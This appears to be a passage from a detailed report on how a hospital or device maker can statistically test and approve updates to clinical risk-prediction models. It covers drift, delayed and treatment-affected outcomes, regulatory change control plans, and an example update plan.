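Suppose the hospital tests 12 candidate updates in a year and re-scores them all on the next year's 6,000 outcomes. If each update really gains either 1 point or nothing, and the hospital counts an update as good when its new score shows a gain above half a point, it will classify almost 90% of them correctly. If 80% of the updates really are good, the hospital will count at least seven of the 12 as good more than 90% of the time. If only 20% are, it will do so about 2% of the time.

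These odds are correct only if the 12 comparisons are independent. The candidates would share the same patients and often much of the same design, so the record would be less conclusive. The hospital could still use it to distinguish a team whose updates usually work from one whose updates rarely do, but would need several more years of candidates to distinguish a 60% success rate from a 40% one.

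## Whether the evidence still holds by the time it is complete

After a 13-month test, the hospital knows how the two versions compared on average over those 13 months. But it has to choose a version for the patients it will see next, and by then the gain may have shrunk or disappeared. Each month of waiting adds 500 outcomes and makes the oldest ones less relevant. How long a test is worth running therefore depends on how quickly the gain changes. (The hospital's figures in this section are again calculations for the example.)

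### The best length for a test

Suppose the true gain moves steadily by *v* points a month, and the hospital estimates today's gain by averaging its latest *m* months of outcomes, with *n* outcomes a month. The estimate has a random error with variance *ψ*/(*nm*), which shrinks as *m* grows. It is also out of date. The patients arrived between *L* and *L* + *m* months ago, so the average outcome describes the gain as it was *m*/2 + *L* months ago, and the gain has since moved by *v*(*m*/2 + *L*). Adding the square of that error to the variance gives the mean squared error:

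ψ/(nm) + v²(m/2 + L)²

The typical error is the square root of this. If *v* is 0.2 points and the outcome takes one month, the typical error with one month of outcomes is 1.4 points, nearly all of it from chance. The error is lowest with four months, at 0.9 points, and rises to 1.5 points with twelve, nearly all of it from the age of the outcomes.

To confirm a 1-point gain at its usual standards, the hospital needs a standard error of about 0.4 points. That takes thirteen months of outcomes, and by then the true gain may have drifted by up to 1.5 points. If the observed gain is 1 point, the current gain could be 2.5 points, or the candidate could now be half a point worse. If the hospital raises its threshold to allow for unfavorable drift, the smallest gain it can confirm with a test of any length is about 2.2 points, which takes seven months of outcomes.

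| Monthly change in the gain | Best length, 1-month outcome | Typical error | Best length, 12-month outcome | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 points | 21 months | 0.4 points | 16 months | 0.5 points |
| 0.05 points | 11 months | 0.5 points | 7 months | 0.9 points |
| 0.2 points | 4 months | 0.9 points | 2 months | 2.8 points |

With a 12-month outcome and fast drift, the gain has moved by 2.4 points since the arrival of even the newest patients in the test. With a one-month outcome, the hospital can confirm a 1-point gain only if it knows the gain moves by no more than about 0.02 points a month. Even then, it would need about 30 months of outcomes.

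Larger updates are less vulnerable to changes in the gain over time. Even if the gain moves by 0.2 points a month, the hospital can confirm the bundle of four changes, which has a 4-point gain and a 40% disagreement rate, after five months of outcomes.

The formula assumes that the gain keeps moving in one direction. If the gain instead changes at random, in monthly steps of about 0.2 points, old outcomes stay useful for longer. It is then best to use about a year of outcomes, but the typical error is 0.6 points, still too large to confirm a 1-point gain. The hospital could also correct for steady drift by fitting a trend line, but it would then need about 53 months of outcomes to confirm a 1-point gain. Drift is unlikely to stay steady for that long, because the gain would have to move by more than 10 points, over half of the range possible when the versions disagree on 10% of patients.

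The old comparison still holds as long as the gain, the difference in accuracy between the two versions, has not changed. If a new type of patient makes both versions 3 points less accurate, the gain stays the same. The dangerous case occurred in the drift simulations of the BAC policy, where the candidate peaked as the current version hit its low point.

The hospital would struggle to measure *v* from its own data. If it compared the same two frozen versions in two successive years, with 6,000 outcomes in each year, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a 1.4-point change in the gain, or about 0.12 points a month. It would probably miss slower drift, although 0.05 points a month is enough to spoil a test of a 1-point gain. The hospital therefore has to rely partly on evidence from elsewhere.

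### How quickly clinical models drift

Several recent studies compare an old model with a newer one on the same patients, which is close to the comparison the hospital needs. *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay* describes ten models for Hong Kong hospitals, each trained on a different year of data from 2008 to 2017 and tested on patients from 2018. The model trained on 2008 data had an AUROC of 0.852 and the one trained on 2017 data had 0.878, a gain of 2.7 points over nine years, or about 0.025 points a month. The best model was trained on 2013 data, so newer data did not always help.

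Drift was faster in *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model*. The AUROC of an unchanged model fell from 0.852 in 2019 to 0.799 in 2024, while that of a model retrained weekly fell from 0.851 to 0.838. The gap grew by about 0.07 percentage points a month on average. Patients' characteristics changed little at first and more from January 2022.

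*Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* covers another emergency department from 2018 to 2023. An unchanged model was right about 83.0% of patients on average, compared with 85.9% for one retrained every six months. Most of the unchanged model's decline came between 2020 and 2022. If the retrained model's advantage had instead grown steadily from zero, it would have grown by about 0.08 percentage points a month.

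To compare such results, *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026) defines an "aging effect":

(AUROC of current model − AUROC of older model) / (AUROC of current model − 0.5)

The denominator is the current model's advantage over chance, so the result is the share of that advantage the older model has lost. By this measure, the 2008 Hong Kong model had lost about 7% compared with the 2017 one, and the unchanged pediatric model had lost about 12% by 2024.

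These rates suggest that 0.2 points a month is fast for ordinary periods and that 0.05 is more typical. The comparison is rough, because a point of AUROC isn't equivalent to a point of accuracy, and a retrained model benefits from having more data as well as newer data. The hospital is also comparing two frozen versions, which both age, so the gap between them may change more slowly than the gap between a frozen model and one that keeps being retrained. Averages also don't show sudden changes. A year-long test that spanned the start of the pandemic could have been badly out of date by the end.

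Retraining more often brought little benefit in either emergency department. In the pediatric study, the average AUROC was 0.843 with weekly retraining and 0.844 with monthly retraining. In the other study, it was 0.892 with quarterly retraining and 0.893 with half-yearly retraining. At those rates of drift, the hospital would lose little by updating twice a year.

A model's calibration usually drifts faster than its ability to rank people by risk. *Algorithmovigilance in AI-Based Oral-Health Surveillance* applies a 2016 model of severe tooth loss to American survey data up to 2024. The AUROC fell only from 0.864 to 0.850, but by 2024 the model predicted about 27% more cases than occurred.

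*Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality* offers an explanation based on a Polish registry of intensive-care patients from 2010 to 2020. It distinguishes level drift, in which overall risk changes but the relative importance of the inputs does not, from structural drift, in which both change. After adjustment for other factors, 15 of 37 associations with death differed between the earlier and later years. Yet the changes partly cancelled out, and a model built on the earlier patients still ranked the later ones well and mainly overestimated their overall risk. A hospital can correct drift in overall risk by recalibrating the model, and such drift may not much affect which of two versions is better.

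The evidence from models in live use is less reassuring. In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four clinical systems for 18 to 24 months, during which their models were not changed. One of them, like the example hospital's model, predicted whether patients would deteriorate. Its AUROC was 0.82 before deployment, 0.81 in the first six months and 0.78 after that. Over the same periods, its calibration slope fell from 1.01 to 0.88 and then to 0.71. The loss of calibration was more closely associated with missing inputs and late data than with changes in the patients. However, ward staff acted on this system's predictions. If they prevented some of the predicted events, the model would appear to have declined more than it had.

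### When change is faster than the outcomes

*When Does Oversampling Help?* (2026) describes delay as a ratio of the time outcomes take to arrive to the time a change takes. At a ratio of 0.25, outcomes arrive before the new pattern has replaced the old one. At 1, they reflect a mixture of the two. At 2, the old pattern is gone before outcomes arrive for the patients it applied to. The ratio would be 2 if a new treatment spread through the hospital in six months and the outcome took twelve.

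A long delay in observing outcomes can make a monitoring system useless. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) tests an alarm that sounds when a model's precision, the share of its positive predictions that are right, falls by more than 5%. In the simulation, precision fell from 0.78 to below 0.70. When outcomes were available immediately, the alarm sounded soon after the decline began. With a one-week delay, it sounded several steps later. With delays of months to years, as in mental health, it never sounded during the simulation.

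Organisations can monitor the inputs while they wait for outcomes, because inputs are available immediately. Kopanitsa found that missing inputs and late data increased before or alongside the loss of calibration. In *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, which used about 590,000 card transactions, a combination of input signals detected every simulated change in the inputs but missed changes in which the risk of fraud changed for the same inputs. Input monitoring can therefore warn the hospital that old outcomes may no longer apply, but an absence of warnings does not show that they still do.

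Fresher outcomes do not always lead to better decisions. When Sadeghian and colleagues removed an 800-case delay, their system's score rose by about 1,800 on one group of data streams but fell by about 21,000 on insect sensor data.

### Learning how cautious to be

An organisation rarely knows how fast its data will drift, so Feng proposes that it use its results to decide how cautious to be. The method, learning-to-approve (L2A), runs several approval strategies side by side and gives more weight to those that have been doing well.

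The strategies differ in three settings, which control how readily they approve new candidates, how far they rely on past performance to predict future performance, and how strongly they adjust to each new batch of outcomes. The least strict strategy approves every new candidate immediately. The strictest always abstains from using a model, which in a hospital could mean referring the patient to a doctor or ordering more tests. Two strategies fall between these extremes. Repeated *t*-tests, which suit stable data, choose the candidate with the best record. MarkovHedge keeps shifting weight among the candidates as their errors come in, so it is better suited to data that change adversarially.

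Each round of L2A works as follows:

1. The developer proposes a candidate and freezes it.
2. Each strategy divides its weight among the candidates and the option to abstain. It excludes any candidate whose loss might exceed the cost of abstaining by more than a set margin. (Loss is a measure of error between 0 and 1.)
3. L2A averages the strategies' choices, giving more weight to those that have done well. It abstains on some patients and gives the rest a blend of the candidates' predictions.
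4. When the outcomes arrive, L2A multiplies each strategy's weight by e^(−λ × loss) and rescales the weights to add up to 1.

λ controls how fast L2A learns, and averaged 1.6 in Feng's simulations. At that rate, the weight of a strategy with a loss of 0.2 in every round grows 17% per round relative to that of a strategy with a loss of 0.3. If the two start with equal weight, the first has about five times as much after ten rounds.

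Feng proves that the expected loss, averaged over all rounds, is at most the loss assigned to abstaining plus a margin. This holds whatever the developer proposes, even if the patients change in response to earlier approvals. The guarantee is possible because the loss assigned to abstaining stays fixed however much the data drift.

The proof requires a known limit on the speed of drift. For any model the developer might propose, the average loss in one round must stay within a fixed distance, *V*, of its average over the last few rounds. In the simulations, *V* equalled the loss assigned to abstaining, so a model with that average loss could have doubled it in a single round. This allows very fast drift, but an organisation that sets *V* too low loses the guarantee. Feng also assumes that correct outcomes for a representative sample of patients arrive in every round, so the method does not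 handle delayed outcomes.

The guarantee is also loose. Feng set the penalty for abstaining equal to the original model's loss, and the margin at 60% of that loss. If the original model had a loss of 0.10, L2A could average 0.16 and still meet the guarantee. The guarantee protects against a serious failure, but meeting it doesn't show that a candidate is 1 point better.

Feng ran simulations of 50 rounds with 75 outcomes each, in four settings:

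- The patients changed whenever the *t*-test strategy approved a candidate, so that the new model did worse than abstaining.
- The patients changed slightly at random every four rounds.
- The patients stayed the same and the candidates kept improving.
- The patients stayed the same but most candidates were harmful.

The *t*-tests did well when the patients stayed the same and badly in the first setting, and MarkovHedge did the opposite. A version of L2A with 12 strategies matched or beat the best single strategy in all four settings, and beat it when the changes were small and frequent. It learned to abstain more when the patients changed in response to approvals and less when they stayed the same.

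The advantage was smaller on real data. MIMIC-IV contains records of more than 40,000 intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital from 2009 to 2019. Feng used these records to simulate a developer who retrained a model each quarter to predict death in hospital. The original model's loss rose from 0.08 to 0.10 over the decade. Approving every update gave an average loss of 0.075, compared with about 0.08 for both L2A and repeated *t*-tests. The dates in the records had been shifted at random by up to a year to protect patients' privacy, which would have blurred any sudden change.

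In the second test, a model predicted the number of stars in Yelp reviews from their text, and 2,000 new reviews arrived each month. The average error of a model trained in January 2008 and never updated rose from 0.85 to 1.15 stars over about ten years. Repeated *t*-tests did best, and L2A did almost as well.

On both datasets, a simpler strategy did slightly better than L2A, but it was a different strategy each time. L2A reduces the risk of a bad choice for an organisation that cannot tell in advance which strategy will suit it. For a hospital, the drawbacks include patients for whom the model gives no answer and a blend of versions that changes every month.

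### When predictions change the outcomes

So far, the hospital's outcome data have been old but correct. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) points out that delay alone makes an estimate lag but does not bias it. Bias arises when the outcomes an organisation sees depend on the model's decisions, and waiting for more of these outcomes does not remove the bias.

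This happens whenever staff act on a correct alarm and prevent the event. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, give the example of TREWS, a sepsis alert system. After hospitals introduced it, doctors ordered antibiotics sooner and fewer patients died.

Suppose that 50 of the hospital's 500 monthly patients would deteriorate without treatment. The model flags 80 patients, including 40 of those 50, so its sensitivity is 80% and half of its alarms are correct. If staff treat everyone it flags and prevent half of those 40 deteriorations, the records will contain 20 deteriorations among the flagged patients and ten among the rest. The model's sensitivity will then appear to be 67%, and only a quarter of its alarms will appear correct.

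The distortion is worse when the hospital compares two versions, because staff act only on the current version's alarms. Suppose the versions are equally good and disagree on 50 patients. Each flags 25 that the other does not, and ten of each 25 would deteriorate without treatment. Each version is therefore right about 25 of the 50. But staff treat the patients flagged by the current version and prevent five of those ten deteriorations. In the records, the current version then looks wrong about those five patients and the candidate looks right. The candidate therefore appears right about 30 patients and the current version about 20, the same result as in January.

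Treatment alone could therefore explain January's apparent gain. More outcomes would make a mistaken approval more likely, since this candidate would pass a test with 1,544 outcomes about four times in five. If the hospital then adopted the candidate and kept the old version running in the background, staff would begin to act on the new version's alarms, and the old version would appear 2 points better.

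Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, measured this bias in simulations where the model itself did not change. When the model raised the probability of treatment by 16 percentage points, its observed sensitivity was wrong by about 40% of the true value, and the share of its alarms that appeared correct was wrong by about 65%.

A decline in measured accuracy can therefore be a sign that a model is helping patients. Conversely, *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* describes models that stay accurate after deployment while doing harm. For example, if doctors stop treating a patient because a model predicts death, the patient may die from lack of treatment, which makes the prediction correct.

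### How to recover the true performance

Ansari and colleagues correct the measurements by estimating how many events the model has prevented. In the example, the hospital would add the 20 prevented deteriorations to the 30 it observed. The model missed ten of those 50, so the hospital would correctly calculate its sensitivity as 1 − 10/50, or 80%. The method depends on an accurate estimate of how well the treatment works. If the hospital thought that treatment had prevented only ten events, it would calculate a sensitivity of 75%, an error larger than most of the gains it is trying to confirm.

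Another approach is to monitor only untreated patients, because no treatment has altered their outcomes. These patients mostly have low predicted risks, so their overall error rate is misleading. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues show that an organisation can still check calibration by comparing predicted and actual risk among untreated patients with similar predictions. This works if staff decide whom to treat using only the prediction and other recorded facts, or if any remaining difference between treated and untreated patients stays constant over time.

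The method detects problems more slowly when staff trust the model too much. In one simulation, staff treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50%, which left few high-risk patients to monitor. If the model deteriorated mainly for those patients, the alarm came much later. Retraining also delayed the alarm, by a median of 80 patients after a large change. After a small change, retraining often restored calibration before any alarm sounded.

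*Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) compares ways to monitor a model that predicts whether patients will return to hospital within 30 days. Staff can respond to a prediction by arranging a follow-up appointment. The table shows the main designs. In the weighted designs, a patient who had a one-in-ten chance of the treatment they received counts ten times.

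| Design | How it works | When it recovers the true performance |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | Compare predictions with recorded outcomes | Only if predictions do not affect treatment |
| Randomized | Choose treatments at random with known probabilities, then weight the outcomes | If every patient has some chance of each treatment |
| Observational | Let staff choose, estimate the probabilities, then weight the outcomes | If every patient has some chance of each treatment and the records include every reason for treatment that also affects the outcome |
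| Overconfidence check | Let staff choose, then look for groups whose predicted risks are too extreme | If the records include every reason for treatment that also affects the outcome |

The observational design also needs a preliminary study of how staff respond to the model. The overconfidence check uses no weights, so it does not need this study, but its result is harder to interpret than a familiar measure such as the share of alarms that are correct.

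Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues compare how soon each design raises an alarm, rather than how large a fixed sample it needs. They simulated up to 4,000 patients, with a sudden change after the 500th. The uncorrected design was sometimes the fastest and sometimes among the slowest. Among the designs that corrected for treatment, the overconfidence check was consistently the most likely to detect the change. Randomization helped only when the change affected patients given the treatment that staff seldom chose. The researchers consider the overconfidence check on ordinary records a reasonable choice for this model.

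That check can show that the current version is failing, but not that a candidate is better. For an unbiased comparison, the hospital could withhold some alerts at random. It would need to do this only for alerts that the candidate would not raise, because both versions raise the others. The next table shows what the hospital would need to confirm a 2-point gain, if withholding every alert that only the current version raises would cause five extra deteriorations a month.

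| Share of these alerts withheld | Outcomes needed | Monthly rounds | Extra deteriorations during the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,544 | 4 | 20 |
| Half | about 2,300 | 5 | about 13 |
| One in ten | about 8,500 | 17 | about 9 |

Withholding fewer alerts harms fewer patients but makes the test much longer, which gives the update's gain more time to change. Ansari and colleagues warn that withholding a model's output is hard to justify once the model is part of standard care. The case for withholding is strongest when the model's two versions disagree, because the hospital does not yet know which one is right.

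## What regulators ask of an update plan

So far the hospital has set its own rules for approving updates. A company that sells a predictive model as a medical device also has to satisfy a regulator, and it normally needs a new authorization for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan spares it from repeating this for every update. When the company applies to sell the device, it describes its future updates and how it will test them. If the regulator authorizes the plan, the company can release updates that follow it without applying again. (The hospital's figures in this section are calculations for the example.)

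### From a discussion paper to guidance

The FDA proposed in its 2019 discussion paper, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, that a manufacturer define a "region of potential changes" around the original device and write a protocol for making and testing those changes. The protocol could cover how often to evaluate new versions, what performance to require, and how to limit what developers learn about test data they reuse. Feng and colleagues took their update cycle from this paper.

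The FDA asked the public 18 questions, including what else the protocol should contain and in how much detail, but it did not choose an approval test. On a page about a research project that began in 2020, it acknowledged that it had discussed the plans only "at a high-level" and called recommendations on performance evaluation an important next step.

The FDA published its final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), in December 2024 and reissued it under the same title in August 2025. More guidance may follow, as the FDA (2026) asked in August 2026 for comments on how to regulate devices that use generative AI, including how to monitor them after release. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) also reports that AI guidance is among the agency's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

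Under the guidance, a plan has three parts:

- The description of modifications lists each planned change, the reason for it and the expected frequency of updates.
- The modification protocol explains how the company will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release it.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change separately and of all the changes together.

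An update plan can cover retraining on new data, some new inputs, and better performance for a particular group of patients, but generally not a new use. In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, a company retrains software that detects when an intensive-care patient becomes unstable, and finds that the new version can also predict instability. The company would have to apply again before making that claim, because the plan did not include it.

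### What the guidance leaves open

For each change, the FDA wants to see the "study design, performance metrics, pre-defined acceptance criteria, and statistical tests". The test data must be "separate and independent" from the data used in development. Updates may come once a year, less often or continuously. The FDA also expects companies to monitor safety and performance after release, and asks whether they have a plan to return to an earlier version.

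The 2024 text sets no sample size, no non-inferiority margin and no limit on the number of candidates a company may test. It does list "How will the sample size be determined?" among the questions for manufacturers to consider. A company may reuse test data if it can explain how it will keep developers from learning about those data.

When an update fails its test, the company has to record the failure and not release the update. If it traces the failure to a cause unrelated to the plan, "performance testing may be conducted again". The FDA does not say how many times, or whether the company should use a stricter threshold when it retests. A company that always found such a cause could repeat a test at the 5% significance level until a useless update passed.

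In the intensive-care example, the time needed to test an update depends heavily on the margin. The company wants to reduce false alarms significantly while keeping sensitivity within *z*% of the original device's. The FDA gives no value for *z*, though it says that a real plan should include specific criteria whenever possible. Suppose the hospital used this rule, a tenth of its patients deteriorated, and the two versions disagreed on 10% of those who did. If the candidate were exactly as sensitive as the original, it would take five months to show that their sensitivities were within 5 points of each other. With a margin of 2 points, it would take 31 months, as long as confirming a 2-point gain in sensitivity.

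The FDA recommends comparing each new version with both the original device and the last modified version. This gives more protection against bio-creep than either comparison alone, but gains can still disappear. Suppose a company applies a 5-point margin to both comparisons, and early updates raise sensitivity from 80% to 90%. Five later updates could each lower it by 2 points, returning it to 80%. Each would be within 5 points of the version before it and no worse than the original. The BAC policy prevents this by comparing a candidate with every version approved so far.

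To market a device through the 510(k) route, a manufacturer must show that it is substantially equivalent to an existing device. As a further safeguard, the manufacturer must compare it with the version of the existing device that the FDA cleared, without any changes later made under an update plan. Manufacturers of later devices can use an updated version for this comparison only after the FDA has cleared that version in a new application.

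### Rules outside the United States

In August 2026, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, in which national regulators coordinate their rules, published *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans*. The document recommends acceptance criteria that are "quantitative, statistically sound, appropriate to the risk, and clinically meaningful". Manufacturers can state the expected frequency of updates "if known". The document is not binding, and some countries may not accept such plans.

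The European Union's AI Act contains a similar exemption. If a high-risk system continues to learn after its release, the provider does not need a new conformity assessment for changes that it determined in advance and documented at the initial assessment. Providers must also collect and analyze data on each system's performance throughout its lifetime. The Act came into force in August 2024, but its requirements take effect in stages. Under the original text, the requirements for high-risk medical devices start in August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed moving that date to August 2028.

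González, Fuchs and colleagues (2024) compare the European and American approaches in *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle*. They find that both emphasize monitoring, but neither makes clear what counts as an improvement or a deterioration. They want manufacturers to settle this before approval, including what to do when a new version is better for some patients and worse for others.

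The exemption could save European companies a long wait. In July 2023, only seven of 35 organisations that assess medical devices for the EU market were offering audits within a year, according to figures that González and colleagues cite.

### How companies use the plans

*Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* reports 1,614 US authorizations of AI-enabled devices between 1995 and June 2026, about 96% of them through 510(k). Most manufacturers of these devices do not use change control plans, according to a *JAMA Health Forum* study covered by Eglovitch (2026) in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. The study's researchers called this a "missed opportunity". Updates of any kind seem rare. González and colleagues cite a finding that only 2% of FDA-authorized AI devices reported an update with new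 data.

Public summaries give some idea of what a plan contains. One covers Apple's plan for the Apple Watch software that looks for signs of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. According to Citeline's *Next 510(k) Third Party Review?*, the summary lists the permitted software changes, a protocol for checking them, and test methods for showing that a changed version is substantially equivalent to the authorized one.

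*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update that a company made under its update plan. The device, Fibresolve, helps diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring disease of the lungs. The new version had to meet the same targets for overall sensitivity and specificity as the original. It also had to be non-inferior to the previous version within subgroups, and no patient's data could appear in both the training and test sets.

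Like the Baseline policy, a fixed target prevents a long decline but lets a later version lose earlier gains. The subgroup comparisons in Fibresolve's plan give some protection against that loss, depending on their margin and the number of patients in each group.

### Checking that an update stays within its declared range

A plan describes where a model will change, so a regulator may want evidence that it did not change elsewhere. Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where Did the Update Go?*, propose a way to provide it:

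1. Before training, the developer declares which cases the update should affect and publishes a digital fingerprint of that declaration, so that nobody can alter it later.
2. After training, the old and new versions make predictions for the same incoming cases.
3. The developer counts how often the prediction changes for cases outside the declared range. Usama and Qadir call this rate "leakage".
4. A statistical test certifies the update if leakage is below a chosen tolerance. The test remains valid however often the developer checks the results.

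The method needs no outcomes, because it only compares predictions. Balachandran's DISCERN can also certify some updates without outcomes, but only if the versions rarely disagree. Usama and Qadir's test works even when an update changes many predictions within its range.

Suppose the hospital's developers add laboratory results to the model and declare that the update will affect only patients with results. Suppose also that half of the hospital's patients, or 250 a month, have no results. With a tolerance of 2% and a 5% chance of a false certificate, the hospital could certify the update after checking 172 of these patients, or in about three weeks, if none of their predictions changed. If the true leakage were 1%, certification would typically take 1,070 patients, or more than four months.

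This check would probably have caught the harm that Siddappa and colleagues found among patients without laboratory results. But a certificate does not show that changes inside the range are good, and leakage can include improvements.

Usama and Qadir tested the method on language models, mainly with 34,136 multiple-choice and classification questions from eleven domains. Ordinary updates changed many answers outside the domain being trained. Training Qwen2.5-7B on medical questions changed 22.1% of its medical answers and 9.9% of its other answers. Its accuracy on the other questions rose by 1.1 points, so a test based on overall accuracy would not have detected a problem.

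They also trained the model to classify science and technology news as business. It did so for 83% of those articles, but about 90% of the answers that changed were unrelated to classifying news, and accuracy on the other questions fell by 10.5 points. "Business" had always been option C in the training examples, and the model had partly learned to choose C.

Usama and Qadir reduced leakage by also training each new version to match the old one's answers on a sample of ordinary questions. Many updates then passed at a 5% tolerance after a few hundred to a few thousand questions, but this training caused one model to lose part of a small medical gain. The method failed for open-ended conversation, where processing requests in different batches changed the substance of 11–21% of responses even when the model was unchanged. A yes-or-no risk model avoids that problem, though Usama and Qadir did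 not test one on patients.

### A plan for the hospital's model

The next table gives example values for the numbers that the FDA does not specify. The values apply when outcomes take 30 days to observe and staff's responses to alerts do not change those outcomes. If the responses do change outcomes, the hospital first has to correct the recorded outcomes or withhold some alerts.

| Part of the plan | Rule |
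|---|---|
| Proposal schedule | Developers freeze one candidate on 1 January and another on 1 July |
| Standard | The candidate must be more accurate than the current version |
| Margin | Its sensitivity must be less than 5 points below that of every version approved so far |
| Outcomes per decision | 3,000, from the six monthly rounds after the freeze |
| Error budget | 2.5% for each candidate, or 5% a year, with a full review every two years |
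| Size limit | The candidate may change at most 20% of predictions, and at most 2% outside any declared range |
| Subgroup checks | The hospital tests accuracy separately in each group it has named in advance |
| Insufficient evidence | The current version stays, and the same candidate gets no second test |
| After release | The previous version runs in the background for six months, and the hospital measures the gain again |

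The hospital decides on the January candidate at the start of August. If the versions disagree on 10% of patients, there are about 300 disagreements, and the candidate has to win at least 168. A candidate with a 2-point gain does so about 93% of the time, and one with a 1-point gain about 40% of the time. If the versions disagree on 20% of patients, which is the size limit, the smallest detectable gain rises from 1.6 points to 2.3. The outcomes are four months old on average when the hospital decides, so a gain that moves by 0.05 points a month has changed by only 0.2 points.

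The sensitivity test relies on about 300 patients who deteriorate, and the two versions disagree on about 30 of them. To pass, the candidate can miss at most four more of these patients than the deployed version misses. For the first update, a candidate with a 2-point gain in accuracy and unchanged sensitivity has about a three in four chance of passing both tests. The plan needs no separate test of specificity, because when specificity falls, accuracy can rise only if sensitivity rises by more than nine times the fall in specificity.

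Later updates must be compared with more old versions. A candidate that has the same sensitivity as an old version but disagrees with it on 20% of the patients who deteriorate passes only about half the time. The experts who carry out the two-year review could therefore remove some old versions from the list, though the FDA would still expect a comparison with the original.

A group that makes up a tenth of the patients provides 300 outcomes per decision. The hospital rejects the candidate if these outcomes show a loss of accuracy, which happens about 80% of the time when the true loss is 5 points. If they show no loss but don't rule out a 5-point loss, the hospital keeps using the current version for that group. This happens about 20% of the time even when the candidate is as accurate for the group as the current version.

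Sensitivity within the group is much harder to check because only about 30 of its patients deteriorate, and the versions disagree on about three of them. Even if the candidate were wrong about all three, chance alone would produce that result one time in eight. A reviewer should therefore also look at which predictions changed for the group and why.

When a candidate fails for lack of evidence, the hospital can include its changes in a later candidate and test that one on new outcomes. The plan does not allow a second test of the same candidate, because each extra attempt would need its own share of the error budget. The exception is when the test itself was faulty, for example because records were corrupted, and the hospital discovered the fault before anyone saw the result.

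Supporters of the four views would change different lines:

| View | Line they would change | New rule | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof before every update | Margin | Sensitivity less than 2 points lower, instead of 5 | Each decision takes about 40 monthly rounds instead of six |
| Frequent updates on weaker evidence | Schedule and standard | A new candidate every month, approved if it wins more than half of that month's disagreements | 72% of candidates with a 1-point gain pass, as do 44% of those with no gain |
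| Fewer, larger updates | Schedule and size limit | One candidate a year, changing up to 40% of predictions | The smallest detectable gain is 2.0 points at the new limit, with 6,000 outcomes |
| More information from each outcome | Outcomes per decision | Look up outcomes only for the disagreements, plus a small sample of the agreements | The accuracy test needs about 300 reviews instead of 3,000 |

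The plan for frequent updates would probably be the hardest to defend to the FDA. In most of the agency's examples, an update needs statistical evidence that performance has improved or stayed within a limit, and in none is it enough that the new version is probably better. The guidance is not binding, so a company could still propose that standard, but it would have to explain why faster improvement justifies more mistaken approvals and how it would detect and reverse them.
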